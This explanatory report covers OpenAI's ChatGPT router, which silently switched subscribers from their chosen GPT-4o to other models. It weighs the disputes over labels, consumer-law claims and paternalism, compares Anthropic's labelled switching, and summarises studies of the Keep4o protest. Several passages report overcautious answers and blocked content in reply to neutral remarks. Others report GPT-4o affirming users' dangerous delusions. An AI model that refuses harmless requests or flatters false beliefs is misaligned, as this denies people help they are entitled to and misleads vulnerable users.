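A label on the reply could fix that, and ChatGPT eventually had one. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, an undated forum complaint, a subscriber reported seeing the label but finding no explanation of it in ChatGPT or its documentation. A help article quoted in Diana's thread explained it by about 11 October. According to the article, the note under a reply began "Used GPT-5" and added that ChatGPT sends some sensitive conversations to "models that handle these topics with extra care". The label may have come before the explanation, or the subscriber may have missed the article. The exact date of each is unclear.

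In its release notes for 3 October, OpenAI repeated that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked", although it warned in a help article against relying on the answer.

Lex called on OpenAI to go beyond a label and publish the exact categories of user intent that trigger a switch. Publishing them could help subscribers decide whether the service suited them, but it could also show a suicidal person how to word a message to avoid triggering a switch. OpenAI could avoid most of that risk by describing the categories in general terms and labelling every switch. It did roughly this in October, although "sensitive topics" is a very loose description.

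ChatGPT has since labeled switches that had no obvious connection with safety. In the 2026 forum thread *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a subscriber who had selected GPT-5.5 Thinking found "used GPT-5.4 thinking" under every response. The subscriber's exported data listed the default model and the model that had answered in separate fields. The subscriber therefore knew about the switch, but did not know the reason for it and could not reverse it.

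### Choice and the subscription

After August 2025, only paying customers could select GPT-4o, so the model picker was part of what they paid for. Nield quoted one subscriber who called the picker "basically UI theater" now that the router could override it. On the developer forum, the subscriber who reported the unexplained label asked OpenAI for a way to lock a conversation to GPT-4o.

Lex turned this complaint into a legal argument. Lex wrote that OpenAI was delivering a different product from the one the user had selected when it silently switched models, and that this could support a claim of deceptive trade practice under laws such as the Australian Consumer Law. Lex thought the problem continued after Turley's statement, because the router was still acting on messages that were far from acute distress.

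The second part of the argument is weak, because OpenAI had mentioned acute distress only as an example. The first part is stronger, because the model picker kept showing GPT-4o while another model answered, and few subscribers read a company's blog to find out what a menu does. OpenAI could reply that it had published a warning and that a subscription buys access to ChatGPT as a whole, including its safety measures. Lex cites no court decision and describes only a potential claim. Lex's own conversation would also make a poor test case, because Lex had selected GPT-5 Auto.

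A participant in Diana's thread suggested that people who wanted to keep GPT-4o use it through the API, OpenAI's service for software developers, where a customer could train a private version and connect it to a chat program. This was a practical alternative for programmers, but most people who liked talking to GPT-4o in an app would have had to learn new technical skills.

Several people in the same thread believed that OpenAI was switching models to save money and using safety as an excuse. They pointed out that GPT-5 was cheaper than GPT-4o in the API. The participant who had suggested the API replied that only the input price differed, and that companies set prices for many reasons besides running costs. The theory also fits September badly, because OpenAI was then sending some messages to reasoning models, which generally cost more to run. It is harder to dismiss for the period after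 3 October, when these messages went to GPT-5 Instant, but nobody in the thread had evidence about OpenAI's costs.

### Paternalism

For many of the users Nield read, the router was like having to watch television with the parental controls locked on and no children in the house. OpenAI released actual parental controls that same week, which probably added to the frustration. Lex accused the company of applying rules designed for teenagers to everyone, despite Altman's promise on 16 September to treat adults like adults. Lex also found the official explanation insulting, because if acute distress is the main public reason for a switch, everyone who gets switched looks like a potential crisis case, including someone who has only written a fond message to a persona.

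Some people with mental illness and some neurodivergent people felt singled out. The Decoder reported that they had been using ChatGPT to organize their thoughts or get through a stressful day, and were now getting more blocked content and overcautious answers to neutral remarks. One accused OpenAI of discriminating against customers "who are safe and want to vent". A sudden change of model is particularly unhelpful to someone who relies on ChatGPT because it is predictable.

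The reply to these complaints is that people in crisis may be the least likely to choose the safer model. Someone whose delusions a chatbot has been confirming has reason to prefer it to one that questions them. The participant who defended OpenAI in Diana's thread reported seeing GPT-4o support "dangerous delusions disguised as 'elevated insight'". If OpenAI had let users turn off the switching, people in that position might have been among the first to do so. Clinicians also rated the newer model above GPT-4o in serious mental health conversations, so OpenAI had some evidence that overriding users' choice of model would help.

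This is a good argument for switching without asking permission when there are serious signs of danger. It is much less persuasive when a user expresses affection or complains about work, because letting GPT-4o answer would usually do little harm.

The Decoder defended the router on different grounds, arguing that OpenAI had designed it for the many users who never explore models or settings. That supports automatic switching for people on the default, but people who had picked GPT-4o had explored the settings and made a choice. However, those who went out of their way to keep GPT-4o probably included many of the users most attached to it, and attachment was one of OpenAI's concerns.

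None of this justifies switching models without telling the user. If OpenAI labeled the safer model's answer, the person would still get that answer. OpenAI could have worried that the label would feel like a rejection, or that users would learn to reword their next message to avoid a switch. Whether a label feels like a rejection depends on its wording, and OpenAI's October note mentioned extra care without suggesting that anything was wrong with the reader. The October note carried just as much risk that users would reword their messages, and OpenAI used it anyway. Leaving the switch unexplained is also risky, because a distressed person may be upset when a familiar voice changes for no apparent reason.

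The argument about paternalism applies to more than the router, because OpenAI also wrote some of its concern about attachment into its general rules. On 27 October 2025, it added a section to the Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section is at the "root" level, which a user's instructions cannot override, so no OpenAI model is supposed to encourage dependence, even if an adult asks for it.

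### How Anthropic handles automatic switching

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also switches models automatically, and it tells users when it does. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which covers two of its 2026 models, describes software that checks every request. If the software flags a request, Claude reruns it on one of Anthropic's Opus models. The user sees a notice of the switch, and a label on the response names the model that wrote it. The model picker then shows Opus, the model in use, for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back.

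Users can also turn the switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves, but they still can't make Fable answer the flagged request. Anthropic restricts what customers can get from the model they chose, as OpenAI did, but lets them decide what to do after a request is flagged.

OpenAI's router was supposed to protect the user, while Anthropic's switching rules mostly protect other people, or the company, from the user. Anthropic lists four kinds of request that may cause a switch: offensive cybersecurity, much of biology, some work on developing AI models, and distillation, which means extracting a model's outputs to copy its abilities. If anything, secrecy is easier to defend in Anthropic's case, since would-be attackers can learn from a visible notice exactly which requests get caught. Anthropic still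 shows the notice, and admits that its checks are deliberately broad and sometimes block harmless requests.

OpenAI could sensibly have copied Anthropic's notice, its label and a picker that shows which model is actually answering, but not the pause. Although pausing the conversation is a reasonable response to someone who wants help with malware, it would be a terrible way to treat someone who has just mentioned suicide. The help page is Anthropic's own account and doesn't show how reliably the notices appear.

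### How many complaints were about routing

The largest study of the Keep4o campaign suggests that routing and similar changes were a substantial grievance but not the main one. Wu collected 61,846 posts that used the campaign's hashtag on X between August 2025 and March 2026, and 57,419 had enough text to classify. Of these, 7.91% were mainly about what Wu calls model configuration interventions, which include routing, safety mechanisms and other changes to how a model behaves. More posts, 15.3%, were mainly about OpenAI's response to users and whether they could trust it.

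Wu separately recorded what the posts asked for. Nearly half of them, 27,560, made at least one demand, and a post could make several.

| Demand | Posts | Share of posts making a demand | Share of all classifiable posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability, including explanations of major changes | 12,748 | 46.26% | 22.2% |
| Access to GPT-4o | 11,613 | 42.14% | 20.2% |
| An end to interventions in model behaviour | 5,746 | 20.85% | 10.0% |
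| More user control over models | 5,463 | 19.82% | 9.5% |
| An end to stigmatizing GPT-4o's users | 3,563 | 12.93% | 6.2% |
| Compensation or other redress | 311 | 1.13% | 0.5% |

People posted more often to demand accountability than to demand GPT-4o itself, which suggests that secrecy mattered to the campaign. But the accountability category covers how OpenAI handled GPT-4o's removal as well as the router, and posting was heaviest around the model's retirement in February 2026. The figures can't show how many people were angry about routing in particular.

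Of the posts that opposed interventions, 39.2% argued that GPT-4o had no adequate substitute and 30.5% cited its style or the quality of its answers. Only 15.2% appealed to users' rights, compared with about half of the posts demanding more user control. Many opponents of interventions might therefore have minded the switching less if they had liked the replies.

Wu's sample consists of people who chose to post under a protest hashtag, and they averaged almost ten posts each. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, classified the posts. Wu has published reliability checks for the reasons, using 200 posts, five models and one human researcher. The main topics and the demands have not yet had the same checks, so small differences between the rows of the table deserve little weight.

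Users had already expressed anger about losing their choice of model in August 2025, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Another compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who snatches away a child's plate.

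Lai then searched the posts for coercive terms, such as "forced" or "imposed", and for words about rights, consent or fair treatment. Rights language appeared in 51.6% of posts that used coercive terms, compared with about 15% of the rest. Coercive terms had no similar link with expressions of grief or betrayal. Lai suggests that people who feel forced into a change are more likely to protest about their rights than simply to mourn what they have lost.

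That is plausible, but only 31 posts used coercive terms, so the 51.6% represents 16 posts. The two measures are also close in meaning, since a person who writes that a company "forced" a change on them is already close to complaining about consent. The posts were written more than six weeks before the router was discovered. They help explain why the reaction to it was so hostile, because many of these users had already lost GPT-4o once without being asked.

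### The GPT-5.1 question session and the end of GPT-4o

In November 2025, OpenAI invited Reddit users to ask its staff about GPT-5.1, which it was promoting as warmer and more conversational. According to The Decoder, the post had more than 1,200 comments and over 1,300 downvotes within hours, and much of the anger was about the router. People who had selected GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 were getting replies marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". The label removed some of the secrecy by showing users the switch, but they were still furious and wanted to be able to turn the router off.

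OpenAI's staff answered only a small fraction of the questions. They seemed silent partly because Reddit automatically hid their answers as suspicious until someone approved them, according to the commentary *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*. Users then downvoted many of the answers that did appear. OpenAI eventually acknowledged that it had "a lot of feedback to work on". Relations were already poor. Earlier that month, Wu recounts, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" had written of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon", and later deleted the post.

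The session drew the people who cared most, and Reddit users in general seem to have been less hostile to the new model. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covers 668,063 Reddit posts about chatbots and reports a backlash around GPT-5 followed by a recovery around GPT-5.1. But the share of posts that were negative about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% by late 2025. The study tracks reactions to new models and does not isolate the effect of the router.

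On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, ending the choice that many complainants had been defending. OpenAI said it had brought the model back in August 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that OpenAI had since given newer models adjustable warmth and a choice of tones.

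OpenAI also pointed out that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's popularity among people who could use it, because it includes free users, who could not select GPT-4o.

Some users tried to build their own versions through the API, which still offered GPT-4o. But according to Wu, four days after the retirement OpenAI removed the API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT, leaving a fixed version from November 2024 as the newest. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, expected most healthy people to cope with losing a favourite chatbot, but thought some could grieve as they would for a friend.

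According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers tailor to particular tasks. Ordinary subscribers had 15 days' notice. Altman had promised them "plenty of notice" in August, VentureBeat reported. When OpenAI announced that May that it would retire o3, an older reasoning model, it gave subscribers 90 days.
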